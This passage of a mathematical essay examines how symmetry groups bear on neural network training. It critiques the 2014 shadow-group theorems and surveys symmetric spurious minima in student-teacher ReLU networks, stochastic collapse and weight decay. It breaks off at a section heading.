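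Paul and Venkatasubramanian avoid the conflict by taking one input at a time. According to their Theorem 3.1, for any network ω and input figure f, there is a map γ from S to S that has the same effect on f as ω. According to Theorem 4.1, γ is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. The homeomorphisms of S do form a group, which is the shadow group.

A network therefore has a different shadow for every input. This helps with the earlier difficulty that only the identity fixes two edges leaving the origin in different directions, because each edge can now have its own map. But training is then no longer a search for one group element, and the theorems don't connect the map for one edge to the map for another.

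The first step in the proof of Theorem 3.1 is meant to match points of the input figure with points of the output figure. The reasoning is that altering a tiny piece of the input changes the output only slightly, so that piece must correspond to some tiny piece of the output. This is wrong for an ordinary network, in which every output can depend on every pixel. Altering one pixel may change the entire output by a small amount, and then no tiny piece of the output corresponds to that pixel.

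Next, Paul and Venkatasubramanian gradually deform the identity into the network, which moves f to its final shape. They use the homotopy extension theorem, which extends a continuous motion of part of a space to the whole space if the part is reasonably well behaved. This gives a continuous map of S, but it may fold S over on itself. For Theorem 4.1, they argue that one can also extend the reverse motion, so the map must be invertible.

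A motion of some points and its reverse can both extend to continuous motions of the whole space even when no homeomorphism of the space takes the points from their starting positions to their final ones. For example, if three beads sit on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and the last two swap places by sliding through each other, both this motion and its reverse extend to continuous motions of the whole line. But no homeomorphism of the line swaps 1 and 2 while fixing 0, because every homeomorphism of the line either preserves or reverses the order of points.

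For grey-scale images, there is a much simpler proof of both theorems. Suppose the network turns an image with continuous brightness φ into one with continuous brightness φ′. Define

γ(x, b) = (x, b + φ′(x) − φ(x)).

This map raises or lowers each point by the change in brightness at its position. It carries the first surface to the second, and subtracting the same amount undoes it. This works whether or not the network is invertible, and however its outputs depend on its inputs.

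The simpler proof also shows how little the theorems establish. The formula uses only the input and the output, so it connects any two images, whether or not a network is involved. If the network reproduces its input perfectly, then φ′ = φ and γ is the identity, which stabilises every figure. Many other homeomorphisms would also work. Paul and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that the map is not unique and say that they only need one to exist. But their argument is about probabilities, so it also needs a rule for which shadow each network gets, and how often.

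The problem is worse for black-and-white images, because their intrinsic space is the plane, which has no brightness axis. A homeomorphism of the plane cannot turn an O into a C, but an autoencoder does this when it fails to reproduce a small part of the ring. The theorems are therefore false in general for black-and-white images, which are the kind used in the calculations with edges and circles in the plane.

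### From homeomorphisms to matrices

The group of homeomorphisms is far too large for a useful count of dimensions, so Theorem 4.2 replaces γ with a matrix g from GL(S), the invertible linear maps of S. This matrix is the derivative of γ, its best linear approximation near a point. Paul and Venkatasubramanian add that if γ stabilises a figure, so does g.

A homeomorphism need not have an invertible derivative, or any derivative. For example, x → x³ is a homeomorphism of the line, but its derivative at zero is zero. The proof uses the inverse function theorem, but that theorem gives the converse, that a map whose derivative is invertible at a point is invertible near that point. One could repair the proof by allowing only smooth maps with smooth inverses.

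The claim about stabilisers fails for some maps. Let γ move each point of the plane at angle θ to angle θ + ½ sin θ, without changing its distance from the centre. This map stabilises the unit circle because it only slides points around it. At the point (1, 0), the derivative of γ is a matrix that keeps horizontal distances the same and stretches vertical ones by a factor of 1.5, which turns the circle into an ellipse. At (−1, 0) the vertical factor is 0.5, which gives a different ellipse. So the derivative is not the same matrix everywhere on the circle, and neither of these two matrices stabilises the circle.

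For a straight edge from the origin, the claim is correct if γ is smooth and fixes each point of the edge. The derivative along the edge is then 1, so g fixes those points too. But this helps little in comparing shapes, because any smooth curve looks straight from close up, and a local approximation therefore cannot distinguish a circle from an edge. Comparing their stabilisers depends on their whole shapes.

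### From matrices back to networks

Paul and Venkatasubramanian use Theorem 4.3 to try to rule out the possibility that a large set of networks corresponds to a small set of matrices, or the reverse. For each matrix that stabilises a figure f, they construct a network that also stabilises f, and they argue that different matrices give different networks.

The network applies the matrix to every point of the input surface. If the matrix tilts the surface, the result may have two heights above the same position, so it is no longer an image. The network then returns a fixed image instead, which is bright wherever f is nonzero and dark elsewhere. As an input gradually becomes steeper, the output can therefore jump to a completely different image. Networks with a sigmoid or ReLU are continuous, so they can't do this exactly. The construction also gives many inputs the same output, but the proof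 of Theorem 3.1 assumes that networks are invertible.

We can avoid both problems by using only matrices that move positions and leave brightness unchanged. Such a matrix g turns an image φ(x) into φ(g⁻¹x), the same rule by which a group acts on features. The result is always an image. On a pixel grid, each new brightness is roughly a weighted average of a few old ones, so a network with no nonlinear step can compute it if the hidden layer is wide enough. With 30 hidden neurons, such a network cannot rotate arbitrary images of 784 pixels.

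Even after this repair, a one-to-one correspondence need not preserve relative volumes. Paul and Venkatasubramanian argue that it should, because if GL(S) is divided into small cells, matrices in different cells give different networks. But different networks can be arbitrarily close together. For example, the map x → x³ is one-to-one on the interval from 0 to 1. It shrinks the part from 0 to 0.1 to a length of 0.001 and stretches the equally long part from 0.9 to 1 to a length of 0.271, which is 271 times as long.

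One can calculate the volumes directly for a simple autoencoder. An autoencoder with N input pixels, no nonlinear step and a hidden layer at least as wide as the input can apply any N × N matrix M. To reproduce an image f, it must satisfy Mf = f, which is N equations for any image that isn't blank. GL_N(ℝ) can turn any nonzero list of N numbers into any other, so all nonblank images are in the same orbit.

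| Figure | Orbit dimension under linear maps of the plane | Orbit dimension under linear maps of 784-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from the origin | 2 | 784 |
| Circle around the origin | 3 | 784 |
| Square around the origin | 4 | 784 |

The ranking of shapes disappears when we count networks instead of maps of the plane. A nonlinear network could have biases that this one lacks, but they would have to come from its design or its data, and Theorems 3.1 to 4.3 address neither. This gap looks the hardest to repair. Doing so would require showing that training moves through networks roughly as a random walk moves through maps of the plane, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

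### Edges made of edges

The most attractive part of the 2014 account is its explanation of deeper layers. A shape that is simple in the space of first-layer features can be complicated in the image.

Paul and Venkatasubramanian illustrate this with line segments. A segment in the plane takes four numbers to specify, so one can treat it as a single point (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) in ℝ⁴. Now draw a straight line in ℝ⁴ between two such points. Every point on the line is itself a segment in the plane, so moving along the line sweeps one segment into another and fills out an area. They call the line in ℝ⁴ a generalised edge, and they describe three shapes that it can produce. Here is one example of each, with coordinates chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

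| Shape | First segment | Last segment | Segment halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapezoid | (1, 0) to (2, 0) | (0, 1) to (0, 2) | (½, ½) to (1, 1) |
| Triangle | (0, 0) to (4, 0) | (0, 0) to (0, 3) | (0, 0) to (2, 1½) |
| Butterfly | (0, 0) to (2, 2) | (0, 2) to (2, 0) | (0, 1) to (2, 1) |

The triangle appears because both segments start at the same corner. In the butterfly, the two segments cross, and every segment in between passes through the crossing point (1, 1), so the shape has two triangular wings. Every polygon is a union of triangles, so Paul and Venkatasubramanian conclude that a network with two hidden layers can learn any polygon.

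Every segment corresponds to two points in ℝ⁴, since either end can come first. If we reverse the ends of the butterfly's last segment, the sweep fills the top and bottom quarters of the square instead of the left and right ones. A convention about which end comes first would remove this ambiguity, but the space would then no longer be the whole of ℝ⁴.

It is harder to say which shapes the second layer should prefer. Invertible linear maps of ℝ⁴ form a group of dimension 16. Fixing two independent points takes eight equations, so a typical generalised edge has an orbit of dimension 8. All three examples in the table have orbits of this dimension, so the account gives no reason to expect one before another. But we can also fill the same trapezoid by sweeping the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) outwards until it reaches the one from (2, 0) to (0, 2). As points in ℝ⁴, these segments are (1, 0,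 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 2). The second is twice the first, so a linear map that fixes one also fixes the other, and the orbit has dimension 4. The trapezoid's orbit therefore has dimension 4 or 8 depending on how we sweep it out, so orbit size is not a property of the shape.

It is also unclear whether a real second layer receives these figures. If a first-layer neuron responds whenever its segment lies inside a lit area, then a filled trapezoid activates the neurons for all segments inside it, in every direction. These segments make up a four-dimensional region of ℝ⁴, and the generalised edge is only a thin slice of that region.

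This part of the account also conflicts with the theorems. Paul and Venkatasubramanian end the sigmoid in a threshold that rounds each value to 0 or 1, so that the output of one layer can be a figure for the next. But the theorems require the sigmoid to be invertible, and rounding destroys nearly all the information in a number. They also compare their principle to renormalisation, a method in physics that repeatedly discards small details and studies what is left. This fits their description of layers, but discarding details can't be a group operation because it can't be reversed.

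They acknowledge that calculating symmetries and stabiliser volumes in these deeper spaces may be very difficult, and say they know of no work on it. The segment example is therefore best read as an illustration of how simple parts can build up complicated shapes, which doesn't depend on any claim about orbits.

### What happened to the account

The paper contains no experiments. It relies on published results, chiefly those of Lee and colleagues from 2009, for the claim that networks learn edges first and more complicated shapes later. Paul and Venkatasubramanian also mention findings from 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and that random combinations of neurons in the later layers represent images as well as single neurons do. They see no specific conflict between these findings and their principle, and leave the explanation to future work. The finding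 about combinations seems to fit their account poorly, because they describe each neuron in the first layer as learning its own figure and expect later layers to work the same way.

The limit they stress most is that the principle covers only unsupervised training. They think it should also apply when many layers learn together rather than one at a time, provided the network still learns by reconstructing its input. They expect the same of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks of randomly switching neurons that researchers also stacked and pretrained layer by layer.

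This type of pretraining was already in decline when they wrote. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) recalls that his laboratory and those of Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun used it between 2006 and 2011 to give networks good starting weights. It helped convince researchers that deep networks could work. They then found other ways to choose the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines, which Hinton compares to an enzyme that is no longer needed once a reaction is over.

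*Representation Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes layer-wise pretraining as "largely abandoned" outside language processing. It helped on some tasks and did harm on others. Supervised training with newer techniques did better even on medium-sized data sets, with around 5,000 labelled examples per class. Pretraining also split training into two phases, and researchers had to finish the second before they could tell whether they had chosen good settings for the first. Pretraining did affect what networks learned, though. The chapter reports experiments from 2010 in which networks with pretraining consistently ended up computing a different family of functions from networks without it.

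"Pretraining" now usually means training all the layers of a language model together to predict the next piece of text. Such a model does not reproduce its input, so the 2014 argument does not readily apply to it either.

The paper was under review for ICLR 2015, a machine-learning conference, when its first version appeared. In January 2015 the blogger behind Nuit Blanche wrote that it pointed to a new kind of regulariser, an extra term in training that favours simpler solutions. That April, in a two-page summary titled *A Group Theoretic Perspective on Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Paul and Venkatasubramanian (2015) kept the intuition about orbits and the sketch of deeper layers but omitted the shadow-group theorems, simply asking the reader to imagine that autoencoders form a group. No later paper seems to develop the shadow-group construction or criticise its proofs, though one may exist.

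Later work on stabilisers tends to start from a given group. For example, *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (2023) assumes that a group acts on the data and introduces EquIN, a method that represents data points as subsets of that group. The method needs no shadow group, because the transformations are already part of the problem and the network does not have to be one of them.

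## Do networks settle on weights with large stabilisers?

Permuting a network's hidden neurons never changes what the network computes, so we can use the group of these permutations to measure how symmetric the trained weights are, without constructing a shadow group. Arjevani and Field did this in 2019 for a small network that learns to imitate another one. In their basic experiment, every solution had a large stabiliser, including the poor ones. Nobody has proved why, and the pattern disappears in some closely related problems. The counting argument from 2014 doesn't explain the pattern, because for weights it favours solutions without symmetry.

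### The student and the teacher

The problem involves a teacher network with fixed weights and a student network that learns to give the same answers. Both take d numbers as input. The student has k hidden neurons, whose weights are the rows w₁, …, w_k of a k × d matrix W. Its output is the sum

ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_k·x).

The teacher has d hidden neurons and its weight matrix is the identity, so its output is ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x_d). The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is half the average squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs, and it is zero when the student's weight matrix W is the identity.

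Permuting the rows of W leaves the loss unchanged because it only reorders the terms of the sum. Permuting the columns has the same effect on the student as permuting the inputs. The teacher's output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, and all orders are equally likely, so the average squared difference stays the same. The loss is therefore invariant under S_k × S_d, where S_n is the group of all permutations of n objects and each element of the product pairs a row permutation with a column permutation. The argument works for any input distribution that stays the same when the inputs are permuted.

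The bell curve has another advantage, which is that the loss has an exact formula. If θ is the angle between two rows w and v, then the average of ReLU(w·x) · ReLU(v·x) is

|w| |v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

Expanding the square in the loss gives a sum of such terms, so one can study the minima without running any training.

### Six inputs and six neurons

With d = k = 6, the group has 720 × 720 = 518,400 elements. As in the earlier 3 × 3 example, the stabiliser of the identity matrix consists of the elements that apply the same permutation to rows and columns. This subgroup, written ΔS₆, has 720 elements, so the orbit of the identity has 518,400/720 = 720 elements. These are the permutation matrices, and all of them fit the teacher perfectly.

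Gradient descent can also get stuck at a spurious minimum, where the loss is above zero but every small change to the weights increases it. In 2018, Safran and Shamir found one for six neurons. Up to reordering, it has this pattern:

```
α β β β β γ
β α β β β γ
β β α β β γ
β β β α β γ
β β β β α γ
δ δ δ δ δ ε
```

Applying any permutation to both the first five rows and the first five columns leaves this matrix unchanged. The stabiliser is ΔS₅, which has 120 elements, so the orbit has 4,320. The table below lists other patterns for comparison. Its last column gives the dimension of the fixed-point subspace, which is how many numbers one can choose freely while keeping the pattern.

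| 6 × 6 weight matrix | Order of stabiliser | Orbit size | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 720 | 720 | 2 |
| Blocks of five and one (ΔS₅) | 120 | 4,320 | 5 |
| Blocks of four and two (ΔS₄ × ΔS₂) | 48 | 10,800 | 6 |
| Three interchangeable pairs | 48 | 10,800 | 3 |
| Generic, with 36 different entries | 1 | 518,400 | 36 |

### What training finds

Arjevani and Field trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient of the loss from a random batch of examples. They ran it 100 times in each setting, usually with d = 20. Each step used a step size of 0.01 and a fresh batch of 1,000 examples, and they stopped each run when the gradient was no longer shrinking noticeably.

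With 20 student neurons and the identity as teacher, every run ended near a matrix with stabiliser ΔS₂₀ or ΔS_p × ΔS_q, where p + q = 20. These are larger versions of the first three patterns in the table. Arjevani and Field call this least symmetry breaking, because the poor solutions lose some of the teacher's symmetry but keep a large subgroup of it. Orbit size alone does not predict which patterns occur. The pattern of interchangeable pairs can have the same orbit size as two blocks, but they had yet to find a critical point (a point where the loss is flat in every direction) with that pattern.

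The solutions' symmetry changed with the teacher's. When ten of the teacher's diagonal weights were 1 and ten were 2, the teacher's stabiliser shrank to ΔS₁₀ × ΔS₁₀, and the solutions' stabilisers were large subgroups of that group. Symmetric solutions also appeared with one or two extra student neurons, with two smoother or leakier variants of ReLU, and with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

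It failed when the inputs were off centre. Arjevani and Field drew them from the interval from −1 + C to 1 + C and raised C from 0 to 1. The symmetry of the solutions faded and then vanished, even though the loss has the same invariance for every C. **An invariant loss is therefore not enough to produce symmetric solutions.**

Asymmetric solutions are available at C = 1 because all inputs are positive, so neurons with nonnegative weights never use the flat part of ReLU. The student can therefore fit the teacher perfectly with any nonnegative matrix whose columns each add up to 1, and almost all such matrices have a trivial stabiliser.

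In networks with four to six layers, the pattern appeared only in the lower layers. Arjevani and Field did not check whether their runs ended at minima or at saddles, which are critical points where the loss can still decrease in some direction. They also say they have no proof of why the minima are so symmetric and don't know whether any of this applies to networks trained on images.

### Calculating the poor solutions

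In *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network*, Arjevani and Field (2021) prove that certain symmetric minima exist. A matrix with stabiliser ΔS_{k−1} is determined by five numbers, however large k is. If the loss at such a matrix has zero slope in the directions that preserve the symmetry, it has zero slope in every direction, so critical points can be found by solving five equations instead of k². The number of neurons, k, appears in these equations as an ordinary variable, and the solutions are power series in 1/√k.

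In *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2021) treat d as a real number and calculate that the ΔS_{d−1} solution changes from a saddle to a minimum at d ≈ 5.71, which is why it first traps gradient descent at d = 6. They also prove that the families below exist for every d ≥ 9. The table lists the number of copies of each solution at d = 20, calculated with the orbit-stabiliser theorem, as a multiple of the target's 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ copies.

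| Stabiliser at d = 20 | Neurons with the wrong sign | Copies, relative to target | Loss for large d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔS₂₀ (the target) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ΔS₂₀ | 20 | 1 | 0.18 |
| ΔS₁₉ | 1 | 20 | 0.30/d |
| ΔS₁₉ | 19 | 20 | 0.18 |
| ΔS₁₈ × ΔS₂ | 2 | 190 | 0.59/d |
| ΔS₁₈ × ΔS₂ | 18 | 190 | 0.18 |
| ΔS₁₇ × ΔS₃ | 3 | 1,140 | 0.89/d |

The third row shows how a network can get stuck with almost the right answer. Nineteen student neurons nearly match their teacher neurons, but the last computes roughly ReLU(−x) where the teacher computes ReLU(x). The difference is −x, which alone would give a loss of ½. Each of the other neurons also has a weight of about 2/d on x. About half of them are active at any time, so together they add about (d/2) · (2/d) · x = x, which cancels the error on average. The number of active neurons fluctuates, which leaves a loss of about 1/(2d). Small adjustments to the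 other weights reduce this to 0.30/d.

These theorems cover minima whose symmetry Arjevani and Field assumed from the start, so the method cannot find an asymmetric minimum or rule one out. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) say they "suspect" that every spurious minimum of this problem has a nontrivial stabiliser, provided the loss curves upwards in every direction around it.

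The same paper explains that adding one extra neuron turns the spurious ΔS_d minimum into a saddle, so gradient descent can escape. Removing the ΔS_{d−1} minimum with one wrong sign takes two extra neurons; with only one, it still exists for d ≥ 8. In these examples, the less symmetric minimum is harder to remove.

Extra neurons can also make the perfect solutions less symmetric. With six inputs and seven neurons, the student can split one of the teacher's neurons into two parallel ones with weights λ and 1 − λ. The loss is zero for any λ between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can stop at any of these solutions. The stabiliser has 720 elements if λ is 0 or 1, 240 if λ = ½, and 120 otherwise.

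### Tensors, graphs and particles

Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a problem without ReLU in *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (2021). The task is to write x₁³ + … + x_d³ as a sum of d cubes (w₁·x)³ + … + (w_d·x)³, starting from random weights. The loss is a polynomial, so exact algebra is possible in the most symmetric cases. For matrices that ΔS_d leaves unchanged, they prove that the off-diagonal weight of a critical point can have at most 20 values.

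For less symmetric cases they used gradient descent, which at d = 12 found spurious minima with large stabilisers. Some of these stabilisers were not maximal, meaning that a larger one would fit between them and the target's. They describe one minimum as having stabiliser Δ(S₁₀ × S₂), but the printed weights don't quite support this. Ten neurons each reproduce one cube. The last two both respond to the eleventh variable, with weights 0.984 and 0.363, whose cubes add up to 1, and no neuron responds to the twelfth. Swapping the last two rows and columns changes this matrix, so the stabiliser is only ΔS₁₀, which is still large, with 3,628,800 elements. Any other two weights whose cubes add up to 1 would do equally well, so this minimum belongs to a continuous family.

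Schneider (2025), in *Ubiquitous Symmetry at Critical Points Across Diverse Optimization Landscapes*, reports observations, without proof, from four further problems with different groups. In one, each of the six corners of an octahedron carries a number, and the group consists of the octahedron's 48 symmetries. Gradient descent always ended with either six equal numbers (a stabiliser of 48 elements) or five equal numbers and one of the opposite sign (a stabiliser of 8). Newton's method, which also finds saddles and maxima, found less symmetric points, but all of their stabilisers had at least two elements. Schneider also reports nontrivial stabilisers at every critical point found in two other problems, one on a graph of three separate edges and one on finite projective spaces (geometries with finitely many points).

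The fourth problem concerns particles in a plane, where the group permutes the particles. A permutation leaves the arrangement unchanged only if it exchanges particles that are in the same place, so a large stabiliser means that particles share positions. With one choice of forces, four particles had eight kinds of critical point. Two of these had trivial stabilisers, but neither was a minimum. Schneider then added a repulsion that becomes infinite at zero distance. Particles can no longer share a position, so every stabiliser is trivial, even at the minima.

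Schneider responds with a broader definition of symmetry, which counts permutations that preserve the interaction between every pair of particles. By that definition, the minimum for four repelling particles has eight symmetries. But changing the definition for the cases where the original one fails makes the claim that minima are symmetric easier to satisfy.

### Must an invariant function have symmetric minima?

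Physicists asked this question long before anyone asked it about networks. In 1971, Louis Michel proved that some points are critical for every smooth invariant function. For example, suppose a function on a circle has all eight symmetries of a square with the same centre. Where one of the square's mirror lines crosses the circle, the reflection fixes the point but reverses direction along the circle. The function's slope there must equal its own negative, so it is zero. The four mirror lines cross the circle at eight such points.

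Michel's theorem applies when no nearby point outside the orbit has the same type of stabiliser. It doesn't cover the weight matrices above, because one can change α, β, γ, δ and ε slightly and keep the stabiliser ΔS₅.

According to Arjevani and Field, Michel later made the stronger conjecture that when a fully symmetric minimum is replaced by less symmetric ones in a family of polynomials, the new minima always have maximal stabilisers. Martin Golubitsky's maximal isotropy subgroup conjecture made a similar claim about equilibria in general, excluding finely tuned cases. Both conjectures turned out to be false.

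Small examples show how they can fail. Let q = x⁴ − 6x²y² + y⁴ and

f = (x² + y² − λ)² + q².

This polynomial has the eight symmetries of the square. When λ is negative, its only minimum is at the origin. When λ is positive, its minima are the points at distance √λ from the origin where q = 0. These eight points all lie between the mirror lines, so their stabilisers are trivial and they form one orbit. This example is finely tuned, since adding a small multiple of q moves the minima onto the mirror lines when λ is close to zero.

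Golubitsky's version needs an example that survives small changes. Take the group of 24 transformations that flip the signs of x, y and z and move the three coordinates round in a cycle, and let

F = x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ + x²y² + y²z² + z²x² − λ(x² + y² + z²).

As λ rises above zero, a critical point emerges from the origin at x = y = √(λ/3), z = 0. Its stabiliser contains only the identity and the flip of z's sign. This stabiliser is not maximal, because it lies inside the four-element stabiliser of a point on the x-axis. Small invariant changes to F move the critical point slightly without removing it. The point is a saddle, but it is still a counterexample because the conjecture covers all equilibria.

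Arjevani (2024), in *Symmetry & Critical Points*, therefore aims for a weaker result. He draws spheres of increasing radius around a symmetric critical point, such as the identity matrix, and marks the points on each sphere where the loss is flat along the sphere. As the radius grows, these points trace out arcs. He proves that, for all but exceptional invariant functions, every critical point close enough to the centre lies on one of these arcs and has at least as much symmetry as the arc. He then works out which stabilisers the arcs can have. For functions of d × d matrices with the teacher's symmetry ΔS_d, these include ΔS_d and ΔS_{d−1}, which are also the stabilisers of minima in the ReLU problem.

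This theorem is the closest thing to an explanation so far, but it applies only near the symmetric point. The restriction matters because minima farther away can be asymmetric. At λ = 1, for example, the polynomial f has eight asymmetric minima that persist under any small change to f and lie at distance 1 from a fully symmetric critical point. The ΔS_{d−1} minimum with one wrong sign lies at a distance of about 2 from the identity matrix when d is large, because one diagonal weight is near −1 instead of 1. We can't tell from the theorem whether that is close enough for it to apply. Arjevani notes that minima of invariant functions can, in general, have trivial stabilisers.

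### Counting copies

Could symmetric weights simply be easier to hit, as Paul and Venkatasubramanian argued for edges? In their account, the shape stays fixed and training searches for a transformation that leaves it unchanged, so a large stabiliser is a large target. Here training searches for the weights themselves, and the group only turns one solution into other equally good ones. **A large stabiliser then means a small orbit, and so fewer solutions to find.**

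If every minimum were equally easy to reach, then for d = 6, 120 times as many runs would end at a minimum with a trivial stabiliser as at the ΔS₅ minimum, because the former has 518,400 copies and the latter has 4,320. For d = 20, the corresponding factor for ΔS₁₉ is 19!, or about 10¹⁷. Random initial weights are also unlikely to be near a symmetric pattern. Weights with the ΔS₅ pattern form a 5-dimensional subspace of the 36-dimensional weight space, so the chance of starting within a small distance ε of it scales as ε³¹.

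Arjevani and Field suggest that the number of copies of each kind of minimum might be a rough guide to how often SGD reaches it. Safran and Shamir had earlier observed that runs end at spurious minima more often as the network grows, which fits this suggestion because those minima also become more numerous relative to the target.

But the number of copies cannot fully explain which minima training finds. The two ΔS₁₉ families in the table have the same number of copies, yet Safran and Shamir's runs reached only the one with a single wrong sign. Their runs also never found the minimum with every sign wrong, although it has as many copies as the target. Arjevani and Field observe that the usual random starting weights favour the families whose loss shrinks as d grows, and they do not know why. For large d the curvature is nearly the same at all of these minima, good and bad, so flatness doesn't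 explain it.

The number of copies a minimum would have also matters only if that minimum exists. Schneider ran gradient descent 30 million times on one problem with four particles, and every run ended at one of four kinds of symmetric minimum. An asymmetric minimum would have had 24 copies, one for each way of labelling the particles, which makes it more surprising that no run found one. Either there are no asymmetric minima or gradient descent reaches them from almost no starting points. Nobody has shown which is true for the ReLU problem. Gradient descent preserves any exact symmetry the weights already have, but this doesn't help answer the question, because random starting weights have none.

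## What could push training toward symmetric weights?

Random starting weights have no exact symmetry for gradient descent to preserve, so something else would have to make them symmetric. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms. Noise from random batches can make neurons merge or vanish, and so can weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Very small starting weights put the network close to a symmetric point, and training then moves it away in stages. All three mechanisms work in small models. Neurons also merge in larger image networks, but there it is hard to separate the effects of noise and weight decay.

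### Symmetric weights stay symmetric

Suppose L(gθ) = L(θ) for every setting θ of the weights and every g in a group of permutations, or of other matrices that preserve lengths. Differentiating both sides gives

∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ),

so the gradient is equivariant. If a subgroup H leaves θ unchanged, then h∇L(θ) = ∇L(hθ) = ∇L(θ) for every h in H. The gradient therefore lies in the fixed-point subspace of H, as θ does, and a step along it cannot leave that subspace. Arjevani and Field point out that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a stabiliser can only grow.

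For example, take two hidden neurons with incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weights u₁ and u₂. If the network's error on an example x is e, and the loss is ½e², the gradients for neuron i are

- e · uᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x for the incoming weights
- e · σ(wᵢ·x) for the outgoing weight.

When w₁ = w₂ and u₁ = u₂, both neurons get the same update, so they stay identical and act as one neuron with twice the outgoing weight. This holds for every batch, because swapping hidden neurons never changes the output. It also holds for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, because Adam applies the same rule to every weight. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that in generic two-layer networks, all the sets of weights that training cannot leave once it enters them, whatever the data, come from symmetries of the architecture.

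None of this shows that training reaches such a subspace. If the loss is smooth, gradient flow that starts outside one can approach it but cannot enter it in finite time, because the same path run backwards would have to leave it.

Whether it does so depends on the curvature of the loss. Let s measure how far apart the two neurons are in some direction. Swapping them turns s into −s without changing the loss, so only even powers of s can appear:

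L(s) = L(0) + ½hs² + …

Gradient flow then gives ds/dt = −hs, so the neurons approach each other if the curvature h is positive and move apart exponentially if it is negative. Symmetry makes the slope zero at s = 0 but does not guarantee that the point is a minimum.

### How noise can attract weights to a maximum

In SGD, the curvature h varies from batch to batch. With learning rate η, each step multiplies s by 1 − ηh, so the step and its noise are both proportional to s and vanish at s = 0.

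Suppose h is −5 for half of the batches and 4 for the other half. The average is −0.5, so the average loss pushes the neurons apart. But a typical run contains about equal numbers of both kinds of batch, so whether the neurons end up moving apart or together depends on the product of the two factors, (1 + 5η)(1 − 4η) = 1 + η − 20η².

| Learning rate | The two factors | Average factor | Product of the two factors | Typical change in s after 100 steps |
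|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 and 0.96 | 1.005 | 1.008 | grows by half |
| 0.05 | 1.25 and 0.80 | 1.025 | 1.000 | none |
| 0.10 | 1.50 and 0.60 | 1.050 | 0.900 | shrinks about 200-fold |

The same point repels the weights at a learning rate of 0.01 and attracts them at 0.1. At 0.1, the average of s still grows, but only because s grows enormously in rare runs.

In general, log|s| changes by log|1 − ηh| at each step, so s tends to zero when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives the approximate condition

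η > −2E[h] / E[h²],

where E means the average over batches. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, derives this condition for reflection symmetries in general. In the example it gives a threshold of 0.049, close to the exact value of 0.05.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, use a continuous version of the model,

ds = μs dt + ζs dB,

where μ is the rate at which the average loss pushes s away from zero, ζ is the strength of the noise and B is a random walk. The logarithm of s then drifts at a rate of μ − ζ²/2, so s collapses to zero when ζ² > 2μ. The extra −ζ²/2 arises because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original.

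They tested this on the loss ¼(s² − 1.5)², which has minima at s = ±1.22 and a local maximum at zero. The predicted threshold is ζ = √3 ≈ 1.73. The simulated paths settled around the two minima with ζ = 0.1 and collapsed onto the maximum with ζ = 2.5.

Two real neurons can differ in many directions, which weakens the effect. If the noise is independent and equally strong in k directions, the logarithm of the distance between the neurons drifts at (k − 2)ζ²/2. This is negative only for k = 1, because random sideways steps increase the distance. Ramachandran and Sra find the same limit in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) and conclude that with more directions, the loss itself or weight decay has to pull the neurons together. Noise in real networks is much stronger in some directions than in others, so the limit does not rule out collapse by noise alone.

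Stochastic collapse also depends on the type of symmetry. The patterns that Arjevani and Field found involve permuting the inputs along with the neurons, which leaves the average loss unchanged but not the loss on a single batch. The noise therefore does not vanish at a poor minimum with such a pattern, so stochastic collapse cannot explain least symmetry breaking.

### Why weight decay favours the symmetric point

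Weight decay adds γ|θ|² to the loss, where γ sets its strength. Suppose that a reflection leaves the original loss unchanged, and split θ into a part θ₀ that lies in the mirror and a part of length s at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

|θ|² = |θ₀|² + s²,

so moving to the mirror lowers the penalty by γs². Swapping two neurons is a reflection of this kind. Replacing both neurons' weights, a and b, with their average lowers the penalty by γ|a − b|²/2.

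Symmetry helps explain merging because it makes the slope zero at s = 0. The penalty raises the curvature there from h to h + 2γ, so the symmetric point becomes a local minimum in this direction once γ > −h/2. At a point with a nonzero slope, weight decay would only shift the minimum. The lower penalty alone does not explain merging, since strong enough decay favours any point closer to the origin.

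A small example shows the difference. Fitting a single weight v to the target 1 means minimising (v − 1)² + γv². The solution is v = 1/(1 + γ), which is never exactly zero. Now replace v with a product uw, which introduces a symmetry, since flipping both signs changes nothing. The loss becomes

(uw − 1)² + γ(u² + w²),

and the best product is uw = 1 − γ for γ below 1 and exactly zero from then on. At γ = 1, the single weight still has the value ½, but the product has collapsed to the symmetric point u = w = 0.

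Ziyin also proves that with enough weight decay, every minimum is symmetric. The proof uses decay strong enough to make the whole loss convex, with a single minimum. That minimum would have every weight symmetry at once, so all the neurons in a hidden layer would be identical. The theorem therefore doesn't describe ordinary training, where some neurons merge and others stay different.

### Do neurons merge in practice?

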